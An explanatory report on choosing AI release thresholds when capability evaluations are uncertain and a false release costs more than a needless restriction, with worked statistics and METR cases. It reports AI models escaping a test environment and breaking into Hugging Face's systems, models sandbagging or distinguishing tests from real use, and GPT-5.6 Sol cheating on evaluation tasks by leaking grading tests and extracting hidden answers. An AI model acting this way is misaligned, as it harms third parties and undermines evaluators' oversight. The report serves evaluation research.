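# Choosing AI deployment thresholds when capability evaluations are uncertain and the two possible errors have unequal costs

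## What is being decided, and what are the two ways to get it wrong?

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can write text, program and carry out tasks on a computer, test each new model before they let people use it. Some tests measure how useful the model is, and others measure how dangerous it is, for instance whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen. Developers and governments then decide whether people can use the model and under what limits. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that highly consequential release decisions rest partly on such tests, but they judge that current methods don't reliably measure what models can do.

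The decision-maker has only a rough measurement of the model's capabilities, and the two possible mistakes are seldom equally harmful. Releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous may do far more harm than holding back one that turns out to be harmless. Statisticians and engineers have long studied how to choose under these two conditions, but the problem is fairly new in AI.

### Scores, thresholds and settings

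A capability evaluation tests what a model can do and produces a score or success rate. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task from computer security. Testers give the model code that contains a vulnerability, and the model solves the task if it exploits the vulnerability to retrieve a piece of hidden information and submits it. If testers run a hundred such tasks, the share that the model solves is its success rate.

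The capability threshold is the true level of a capability at which the model needs a different deployment setting. It is set by thinking about harm, before any testing. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, points out that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a constraint that now keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. Someone has to work out where that happens and translate it into a level that testers can measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also puts thresholds first, followed by evaluations that can show when a model is getting near them. Gekker and colleagues add that experts should agree on the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute after the results are in does much more damage. Most large developers now have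 thresholds of some kind; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists them in nine of twelve published company policies.

The evaluation cut-off is the test score at which the decision changes. It need not equal the capability threshold, which is the level of true capability that matters. A bridge may be able to bear 40 tonnes but have a posted limit of 30, because nobody weighs every lorry exactly and nobody is quite sure of the 40. The difference is a safety margin, which metrologists (people who study measurement) call a guard band. For an AI model, the cut-off is a choice about how to act on an imperfect measurement of its capability.

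The decision-maker chooses a deployment setting. The simplest choice is whether to release the model or hold it back. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A developer can also limit who gets access, for example by offering a model that is good at finding software flaws only to security firms whose identity it has checked. Or it can release the model to everyone with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025 when testing could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

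Other settings are matters of degree. A software firm that uses an AI agent (a model that carries out many-step work with little supervision) must decide how long the agent may run before a person checks its work, which could be ten minutes or a whole weekend. Similarly, somebody has to choose the score at which a filter blocks requests if it rates their danger from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 may block some chemistry homework, while one of 0.95 may let through a request for help making a nerve agent.

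### The two errors and who pays for them

Whatever the kind of setting, a choice between a looser and a stricter one can turn out in four ways.

| | Looser setting chosen | Stricter setting chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **True capability warrants the stricter setting** | False release | Correct restriction |
| **True capability warrants the looser setting** | Correct release | Needless restriction |

A false release means choosing a looser setting than the model's true capability warrants, and a needless restriction means choosing a stricter one. The rows of the table refer to true capability, which nobody observes directly, so the errors are hard to count even afterwards. An accident may reveal a false release, but a needless restriction produces no event that would reveal it.

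Governments risk two similar errors when they regulate AI. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society unprotected.

A false release largely harms outsiders. Bengio and colleagues observe that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent them. CSIS reports that in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This was not a public release, but OpenAI had confined the models less tightly than their ability warranted, and the intrusion harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in that decision. KTVU lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta in the same year.

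The developer is the first to lose from a needless restriction. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, he spoke of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei has an interest in making these sacrifices known, and neither statement includes a figure, but a company that sells access to models plainly loses some revenue by withholding it.

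Unnecessary restrictions can harm people other than the developer. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, and CSIS concludes that policy should get cyber-capable models to defenders before attackers have them, rather than restrict such models too heavily. Gekker and colleagues warn that if an evaluation keeps triggering restrictions that prove unnecessary, people may have stopped trusting it by the time a real danger appears.

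The cost ratio, L, is the cost of a false release divided by the cost of a needless restriction. With L = 20, one false release is as bad as twenty needless restrictions. L depends on whose losses are counted. A developer bears nearly all of the cost of a needless restriction but only some of the cost of a false release, so if it counts only its own losses, its L may be much lower than the public's.

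### Which way caution points

People often ask for a "conservative" reading of an evaluation, but the word is misleading because it can mean either a high or a low estimate of a capability, depending on what the capability is for.

When a capability is dangerous, underestimating it is the worse mistake, so caution means assuming that the model is stronger than it tested. The reverse is true when people rely on the capability, because the worse mistake is then to overestimate it. Suppose a hospital needs a model to flag at least 95% of dangerous drug combinations. A false release here would mean relying on a model that catches fewer. In a test the model catches 97 of 100, but a model with a true rate of only 94% would do at least that well in about one test in seven. A cautious hospital would therefore want a higher score or a longer test.

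Bengio and colleagues describe two known faults of evaluations. Models sometimes perform worse in tests than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Models can also use shortcuts on multiple-choice questions that inflate their scores. Sandbagging is the greater worry for someone testing for a dangerous skill, and inflated scores are the greater worry for the hospital.

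In seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared, the company states that it intends to test models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities. This usually means giving the model good tools and expert prompting. That is the right precaution when testing for a dangerous skill, but it can mislead when ordinary users will depend on the skill, because a score achieved with expert help may overstate how well the model will perform for them.

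Some skills are both dangerous and useful. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as the people who patch the software. One test may then have to inform two decisions, each with its own cut-off.

### A running example

Suppose that testers give a model 100 tasks that need a hazardous skill, such as the break-in tasks described above, and it solves 20. Suppose also that experts have set the capability threshold at a true success rate of 30%, and that a false release would be 20 times as bad as a needless restriction. The choice is whether to release the model or hold it. These numbers are invented, so the results computed from them are only illustrations.

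The obvious move is to compare 20% with 30% and release the model. This treats the score as if it were the true success rate, which is the share of tasks the model would solve if testers could set it an endless supply of similar ones and draw out everything it can do. A hundred tasks are a sample, and another hundred would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that scatter. For a success rate p on n independent tasks it is

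√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The threshold lies two and a half standard errors above the score.

A one-sided confidence bound turns the scatter into a limit on the true success rate. For 20 successes in 100 tasks, the upper 95% bound is about 27.7%. The true rate will exceed a bound computed this way in at most 5% of tests. That 5% describes the procedure over many uses, not the chance that this particular model's true rate is above 27.7%. Someone who wanted to rely on the skill would use the lower bound instead, about 13.7%.

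The upper bound is still below 30%, which seems to support release, but it accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that measured rates of harmful output depend on the testers' methods and scoring rule as well as on the model, so changing either can change the rate even when the model stays the same. The same applies here. If better prompting would have brought this model to 32 tasks, the standard error of 4 points does not reflect that. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what it could be made to do.

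Putting the cut-off at the threshold itself, so that any score under 30 leads to release, causes a further problem. A model whose true rate is exactly 30% would pass such a test 46% of the time. A model with a true rate of 35% would pass about 12% of the time, and a harmless model with a true rate of 25% would fail about 15% of the time. Factory engineers know this pattern from approving production processes after measuring only a few parts. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that under a fixed cut-off neither error has a single probability, because both vary with the true level and the sample size. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026) adds that small fluctuations in the estimate can flip the decision when the true level is close to the cut-off.

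The comparison of 20% with 30% also leaves out what people had reason to believe before the test. Prior odds express this: how likely the model was to be above the threshold, relative to below it, before anyone saw the score. Perhaps its predecessor came close to 30% and this model is larger, or perhaps it is a small model from a family that has never done well at such tasks. Kaur sets out how a result changes the odds:

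odds after the test = prior odds × (probability of the result if the model is dangerous ÷ probability of the result if it is not).

For simplicity, suppose the model's true success rate is either 30%, which counts as dangerous, or 20%, which does not. A model with a 20% rate solves exactly 20 tasks in about 9.9% of tests, and one with a 30% rate does so in about 0.76%. Solving exactly 20 tasks therefore multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.076. If those odds were even before the test, the chance that the model is dangerous is now about 7%. If they were one to four, it is a little under 2%.

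Whether 7% is low enough depends on the costs. If a needless restriction has a cost of 1 and releasing a dangerous model has a cost of 20, the expected cost of release is 0.07 × 20, or about 1.4, and the expected cost of holding the model is 0.93 × 1. Holding has the lower expected cost, even though the score was ten points below the threshold and the confidence bound was also below it. With a 2% chance of danger, release has the lower expected cost. The two expected costs are equal at a probability of 1 in 21, a little under 5%. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same rule for factory approvals, allowing approval only if the probability of failure is no higher than the cost of a false rejection divided by the sum of the two costs.

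Suppose the developer decides alone and would bear only a quarter of the damage from a false release. Its private cost ratio is then 5 instead of 20, and the tipping point moves from 1 in 21 to 1 in 6. With even prior odds and the same 20 tasks solved, the developer's best choice for itself is to release the model, even though the public would be better off if it were held.

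## How uncertain are capability evaluations, and in which direction?

In the running example, whether to release or hold the model depends on how likely its true success rate is to exceed 30%, which depends in turn on how far the measured 20% may be from the truth. Some of that error comes from chance in the choice of tasks, and statisticians can estimate its size from the results with a confidence interval. The interval leaves out the rest, which can be much larger and comes from how the testers ran the test, how closely the tasks resemble real use, and what people do with the model afterwards.

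### Chance in the choice of tasks

For 20 successes in 100 independent tasks, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The usual way to turn a standard error into a bound is the normal approximation, which treats the scores from repeated tests as a bell curve around the true rate. One value in twenty on such a curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors below the centre, so the upper 95% bound is

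20% + 1.645 × 4 points = 26.6%.

The 27.7% bound given earlier is exact. It comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. The approximate bound is too low because it uses a standard error calculated from the observed score. If a model's true rate is 30% but the tasks happen to suit it badly, its score is low and the error bar calculated from that score is too narrow. For a model with a true rate of 30%, the upper bound should fall below 30% in at most 5% of tests. The approximate bound does so in about 7.5% of tests with 100 tasks and nearly 11% of tests with 20. When the skill is dangerous, a bound that is too low makes mistaken release more likely.

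The approximation is least accurate for small evaluations. A model that solves 4 of 20 tasks also scores 20%, but the approximate upper bound is 34.7% and the exact one 40.1%. The total number of tasks matters less than the number of successes or failures, whichever is smaller. The hospital that tested a model on 100 dangerous drug combinations saw only three misses, so the approximation is poor there too, with a lower bound of 94.2% against an exact 92.4%. If a model solves no tasks, the approximate standard error is zero, as if the score had no uncertainty. A computer can calculate the exact bound instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation when either count is small.

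Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose that the 100 tasks form 20 families of five, and that the tasks in a family all involve the same kind of software flaw. A model that can exploit the flaw once will probably manage it in the other four tasks, so testers learn less from the fifth task than from the first. The within-family correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if success on one task gives no clue to success on the others, and 1 if the model always solves either all of a family or none of it. With m tasks in each family, the variance of the score (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor called the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, that factor is

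1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The standard error is now 4 × √3 = 6.9 points, and the upper bound is 31.4%, above the level of concern. The model has solved the same 20 tasks as before, but the 100 tasks provide only as much information as 33 independent ones. With a sample that small, the exact method would give a bound nearer 35%.

A smaller correlation than that would be enough to change the answer, because the approximate bound reaches 30% once ρ is about a third. Writing more variants of the same tasks would not help much. If the testers doubled every family from five tasks to ten, they would have 200 tasks, but the standard error would only fall from 6.9 points to 6.6. Adding twenty new families of five instead would lower it to 4.9. Repeated attempts at one task also form a family, so a developer who runs 20 tasks five times each does not have 100 independent results.

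### Errors that more tasks do not reduce

With 10,000 independent tasks and the same 20% score, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the upper bound 20.7%. The testers would then have a very precise estimate of how well the model can do on tasks of this kind with their own set-up. But a confidence interval addresses only the first of Kaur's three requirements for reasoning from a test to real use, which is that the sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from chance. The test inputs must also represent those in real use, and a pass must reflect something general about the model, not just that it has learned to pass.

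Adding more test tasks does not reduce the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model can do and what testers get it to do. Testers have limited time, while someone who obtains the model later may have months, better tools and more computing power. The gap lowers the score below the model's true capability because testers can miss a skill the model has but cannot elicit one it lacks.

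In the running example, even a modest elicitation gap greatly raises the chance that the model's true capability is above 30%. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about the true rate before the test. The simplest is that all rates are equally plausible, so that the bell curve around 20% describes how likely each true rate is. With no gap, a rate of 30% is 2.5 standard errors above the score, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.6%. If better elicitation would raise success by a quarter, so that a rate of 20% would become 25%, the model's true capability is above 30% whenever its rate under the testers' own set-up is above 24%, because 24 × 1.25 = 30. That is only one standard error above the score, so the chance rises to about 16% if the tasks are independent, and about 28% if they come in the families described above.

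With the tipping point at 1 in 21 (about 4.8%), the developer should release the model at 0.6% and hold it at 16%. An elicitation gain of only an eighth, from 20 tasks to between 22 and 23, is enough to reach the tipping point. Ruling out a gain that small would take very thorough testing.

Nobody can measure the full gap between what a model shows in testing and what it can do, because that would require a comparison with the best possible elicitation. Testers can compare one attempt with a better-equipped one, and the difference gives a minimum size for the gap. They can also ask the developer for more access. When the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its own agent software, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). With such access, testers are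 less likely to overlook a skill, but they still can't be sure they have found everything.

Models may also deliberately underperform on evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes a low score weaker evidence of low capability.

A score also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from what developers do after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. Someone can therefore make a model more capable after it has been tested. In the example, a gain of an eighth after release would have the same effect as an elicitation gap of an eighth, again leaving the score too low. The testers' result would have been right for the model as it stood, but the release decision also covers what the model will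 be able to do later.

Contaminated tasks push the score up instead. A task is contaminated if it, or a close copy, was in the model's training data, so the model can recall the answer without having the skill. Suppose ten of the 100 tasks had leaked this way, and the model solved all ten from memory and ten of the other 90. It would score 20%, but its score on the uncontaminated tasks would be only 11%. Contamination leads to needless restriction when the skill is dangerous, and to false release when people will rely on the skill, as in the hospital example.

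A tester who suspects both contamination and weak elicitation cannot assume that the two cancel out, because the size of each effect is unknown. Some decision rules therefore use a range of possible biases instead of a single correction.

### Test results as a lower bound

If weak elicitation is the main problem, a positive result shows that the AI model has at least the capability tested, while a negative result is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model on this idea in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale, from mild to severe, and order the tests along it. The tests at each level have some sensitivity, which is the rate at which they detect a capability that is present. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects something. Bova and colleagues also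 rule out false alarms by assuming that tests for levels above the AI model's true level always come back negative.

It follows that the testers miss a threshold crossing only if every test between the threshold and the model's true level fails to detect anything. The probability of that is

exp(−R),

where R is the test sensitivity added up over all the levels in between. If the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit of danger and the model is 5 units past the threshold, R is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%. If the model is only 1 unit past, the chance is 61%. Testers are therefore most likely to miss a crossing when it has only just happened.

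Bova and colleagues worked through hypothetical cases in which AI systems advance steadily along a scale from 0 to 10, and asked how likely testers were never to notice that the systems had crossed a threshold at 5. With sparse but even testing, the chance was just under 0.1. It rose to 0.4 when the tests thinned out from level 6 upwards because nobody had built the harder ones. When the threshold was moved up into the thinly tested region, the chance exceeded 0.8, and good testing at the lower levels made little difference. When most of the tests were well above the threshold, testers had a good chance of noticing the crossing eventually, but until then they badly underestimated how dangerous the systems had become. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, and they warn that competition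 between developers tends to draw effort away from the second kind.

On average, the estimate is too low. If sensitivity is constant, the shortfall settles at 1 divided by the sensitivity, so with a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit, the testers' estimate is typically two units below the true level. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula subtracts the true level from the estimate, so the bias is negative.

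The formula probably understates the chance of a miss, because it treats detection at each level as independent. In practice, the same team often runs all the tests with the same tools, so poor prompting would affect every result. The assumption of no false alarms may also be wrong. A test result is a lower bound on capability only if a model cannot pass without the skill being tested, and models have found ways to do that.

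### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR has people with the relevant skills do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

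When METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

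| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the interval in the first row is eight times the lower end, but the estimate in the last row is more than 23 times the estimate in the first. Both of the other estimates fall outside the first interval. That interval is calculated with the scoring rule fixed, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the rule.

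Each rule depends on a guess about what Sol would have done if it could not cheat. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol would have failed those tasks without cheating, which is likely to understate its ability, since a model may cheat on a task it could also solve. Counting them as successes assumes that Sol would have solved the tasks anyway, which probably overstates its ability. Throwing them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, because Sol had cheated on them. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is between five and six years of full-time work.

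The same thing could happen in the running example. Suppose the model solved 20 tasks properly and in another 12 found the hidden information in a file the testers had forgotten to remove. Its score is 20% if those 12 count as failures, about 23% if the testers discard them, and 32% if they count as successes. Only the last is above the threshold, and the testers can't decide which score to use by calculating standard errors. They would have to remove the file and run the 12 tasks again.

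Sol's first interval is also lopsided, reaching 6 hours below the estimate and almost 29 above it. Some of this follows from the logarithmic scale, where an interval that spans equal ratios on both sides of the estimate covers more hours above it than below. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Each end differs from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2. Sol's interval is uneven even in ratios, with its lower end a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and its upper end a factor of 3.5 above.

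METR's time-horizon estimates are more uncertain upward than downward, probably because it has too few hard tasks. A strong model's successes on short and medium tasks rule out a low horizon, but ruling out a very high one requires long tasks on which the model fails. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the same problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements, and says she does not take the specific number literally.

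METR does not consider any of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement. The result depends too heavily on how well METR detects cheating and how it scores cheating attempts, and the highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might have found a different rate with the same model.

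METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. In the terms of the running example, the test barely changed the odds, so the conclusion depended mostly on the prior odds. OpenAI, whose model was being tested, supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

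Besides cheating, changes to the statistical model, task set or testing software can move these estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent AI models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. It said that results were becoming more sensitive to modeling choices as AI models solved more of the tasks. In January, METR (2026) changed its task set and testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although most of the new estimates stayed within the old intervals.

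Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set a cut-off in hours with a twofold margin would be requiring different amounts of caution depending on where the cut-off fell.

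### From the test to real use

METR published a new set of measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, which should ease the shortage of hard tasks. It also added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

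Most capability evaluations use tasks whose answers a computer can check, because they cost little to grade. Developers can also train models more easily on these tasks, so scores may overstate how far someone can rely on a model for work where success is hard to define.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies, he finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR-style horizons at the same success rate, which he infers from a general index of benchmark scores, are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

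These ratios are rough. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, and the horizons it is compared with are inferred, not measured. The two sides also measure task length differently. METR's task lengths refer to a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Even if the full factor of ten applied, a gap of three to four times would remain, and a firm that used the benchmark directly to decide how long to leave an agent unattended would set a limit several times too long.

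For dangerous skills, it is less clear whether tests overstate or understate what a model can do in real use. Real computer networks are messier than test environments, and some have defenders watching them, so a model may do worse there than in the test. But attackers can choose the weakest target, do the hardest steps themselves and try again after a failure. How much trying again helps depends on whether the model fails at random or always on the same tasks. If it has an independent 20% chance of solving a task at each attempt, ten attempts will produce at least one success 89% of the time. If it always solves the same 20 tasks out of 100 and never the other 80, further attempts don't help the attacker. Both models would score about 20% on a single run through the tasks, so testers have to run each task several times to tell them apart.

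## If the costs of both errors can be estimated, where should the cut-off go?

If the decision-maker can estimate the cost of both errors, the natural choice is the setting with the lower expected cost, which is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability. The cut-off then depends on the cost ratio L, how uncertain the test is, and what people believed about the model before testing it.

### From costs to a limit on the probability

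Let p be the probability, after the test, that the model's true capability is above the threshold. Count a needless restriction as a cost of 1, so that a false release costs L. Releasing the model is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of release is pL. Holding it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of holding it is 1 − p. Release has the lower expected cost when pL < 1 − p, which rearranges to

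p < 1/(1 + L).

For L = 20, the limit is 1/21, the 4.8% tipping point from the running example. The limit is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and about 1% if a false release is 100 times as bad as the other error.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) derives the same kind of break-even point for any choice between acting and holding back. It adds that each action's cost must be measured as the difference between its result and the best result available in the same situation. Suppose that holding any model costs $10 million in lost sales, and that releasing a dangerous one does $210 million of damage. L is 20, not 21, because holding a dangerous model also loses $10 million, so releasing it is only $200 million worse.

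Restrictions can also cause harm. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) gives the example of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, some may add to global warming, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Because such side effects occur whether or not a restriction was necessary, they make a needless restriction worse and a correct one less valuable, so they lower L.

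L also depends on who else has the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of AI systems that anyone can download. It concludes that the security value of a restriction depends on how long it delays each group of users, how useful the capability would be to them, and how many defenders have access in the meantime. If attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere in three months, withholding this one prevents only three months of harm. The paper recommends that developers write down each group's chance of access with and without release, and the events that would lead them to reconsider the decision, such as a foreign developer publishing a comparable model.

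Each pair of settings has its own L, so a developer with three options needs more than one limit. In the running example, suppose that offering the model only to vetted security firms would prevent 90% of the harm from a false release, and would cost a fifth as much as a full hold if the model is harmless. The expected costs are then 20p for general release, 0.2(1 − p) + 2p for vetted access, and 1 − p for a hold. General release has the lowest expected cost when p is below 1.1%, vetted access between 1.1% and 29%, and a hold above that. At p = 7.5%, the developer would hold the model if the only alternative were general release, but vetted access has about a third of the expected cost of a hold. Kaivanto makes the general point that a precaution must be specified before anyone can judge whether it is justified.

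### From the probability to a safety margin

Turning the limit on p into a test score requires an assumption about how likely each true success rate is. The simplest is the one used earlier, that all rates were equally plausible before the test (a flat prior) and that the error is roughly bell-shaped. The true rate then follows a bell curve centred on the score, with a spread of one standard error, s. If the threshold is T and the score is x, the probability that the model is above the threshold is

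p = 1 − Φ((T − x)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard errors above its centre. For p to be below 1/(1 + L), Φ((T − x)/s) must exceed L/(1 + L). The developer should therefore release the model only if

x < T − z × s, with z = Φ⁻¹(L/(1 + L)).

The safety margin is z standard errors. The table gives its size for several cost ratios and the resulting cut-offs for the running example. The standard error is 4 points if the 100 tasks are independent and 6.9 points if they come in the families of five described earlier.

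| L | Limit on p | Margin (z) | Cut-off, independent tasks | Cut-off, clustered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.97 | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.67 | 23.3% | 18.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.33 | 20.7% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 17.6% | 8.6% |

If both errors are equally costly (L = 1), the cut-off equals the threshold. The margin between them grows slowly as L rises, and raising L from 20 to 100 adds only two-thirds of a standard error. With L = 20, the clustering of the tasks lowers the cut-off by nearly 5 points, about as much as raising L from 20 to several hundred would if the tasks were independent.

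With the same score and costs, the decision depends on whether the tasks are independent. If they are, p is 0.6%, as before, so the developer should release the model. If they are clustered, the threshold is only 1.44 standard errors away and p is 7.5%, so the developer should hold it.

The bell curve understates p here, for the same reason that the approximate confidence bound was too low. Using the exact distribution instead raises p from 0.6% to 1.4% for independent tasks and from 7.5% to about 12% for clustered ones. Neither decision changes at L = 20. With independent tasks, the exact method allows release if the model solves at most 22 tasks.

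A flat prior is also an assumption that affects the result. The first calculation for this model gave a 7% chance of danger from the same score of 20 out of 100. It assumed that the true rate was one of two equally likely values, which put half of the prior probability on 30%, the dangerous rate that best fits a low score. The flat prior spreads the probability for dangerous models over every rate from 30% to 100%, most of which are almost impossible to reconcile with 20 successes.

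A developer that knows something about a model's predecessors should use that knowledge instead. Suppose that, before the test, forecasters expected a true rate of about 35%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Weighting the forecast and the score by their precision (1 divided by the variance) gives a new estimate of 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The chance that the true rate is above 30% is now 9%, so the developer should hold the model even if the tasks are independent. The forecast lowers the cut-off from 23.3% to 18.3%.

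### The cost ratio behind a 95% bound

Many people would require the upper 95% confidence bound to be below the threshold, which is a margin of 1.645 standard errors. Under the assumptions above, this is the best choice only if L/(1 + L) = 0.95, which gives L = 19. Anyone who uses a 95% bound out of habit is therefore acting as if a false release were 19 times as bad as a needless restriction. A 90% bound corresponds to a cost ratio of 9 and a 99% bound to a ratio of 99.

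The 5% level has little to do with the costs of errors. Kaivanto traces it to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 called one in twenty a convenient cut-off and whose widely used tables listed only selected levels. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wrote in 1933 that investigators should balance the two kinds of error to suit the problem, but using the 5% level became a habit.

Kaur uses the expected-cost rule to work out how long a test must be. After the test, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1/L. If the prior odds were even and L is 100, a test that finds no failures must therefore cut the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes at least 915 trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. He considers the first number well within reach of current practice and the last out of reach.

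The number of trials needed in such a test grows with the logarithm of the cost ratio L, so raising L from 100 to 10,000 would only double it. A tenfold fall in the harm rate would multiply the number of trials by ten. For rare failures, a regulator therefore gains more from knowing how rare the harm is than from knowing the cost ratio precisely.

### Kaivanto's model of a regulator

Kaivanto applies signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. In his model, an innovation is either harmless or harmful, and a regulator sees a test result that tends to be higher for harmful innovations. The results for the two kinds form two bell curves with the same spread. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, d′. When d′ = 0, the test is no better than chance.

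The regulator restricts anything that scores above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful innovations and restricts more harmless ones. The expected cost is lowest where a result is exactly

1/(L × prior odds)

times as likely to come from a harmful innovation as from a harmless one. Measured in standard deviations above the average score of the harmless kind, that cut-off is

x* = d′/2 − ln(L × prior odds)/d′.

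When the costs are equal and the prior odds are even, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. A higher L or higher prior odds lower the cut-off. Because the formula divides the logarithm by d′, these changes move the cut-off furthest when the test is poor (when d′ is small).

For L = 20 and even prior odds, the model gives these results:

| Discriminability (d′) | Cut-off (x*) | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models released | Expected cost per model |
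|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 99% | 0.02% | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 69% | 0.6% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.22 |

Restricting every model without testing any would have an expected cost of 0.5, since half the models are harmless and each needless restriction costs 1. A test with d′ = 1 barely lowers that cost. Improving the test from d′ = 2 to d′ = 3 barely changes the share of dangerous models released but more than halves the share of harmless models restricted. A developer that complains of needless restrictions therefore has good reason to pay for better tests.

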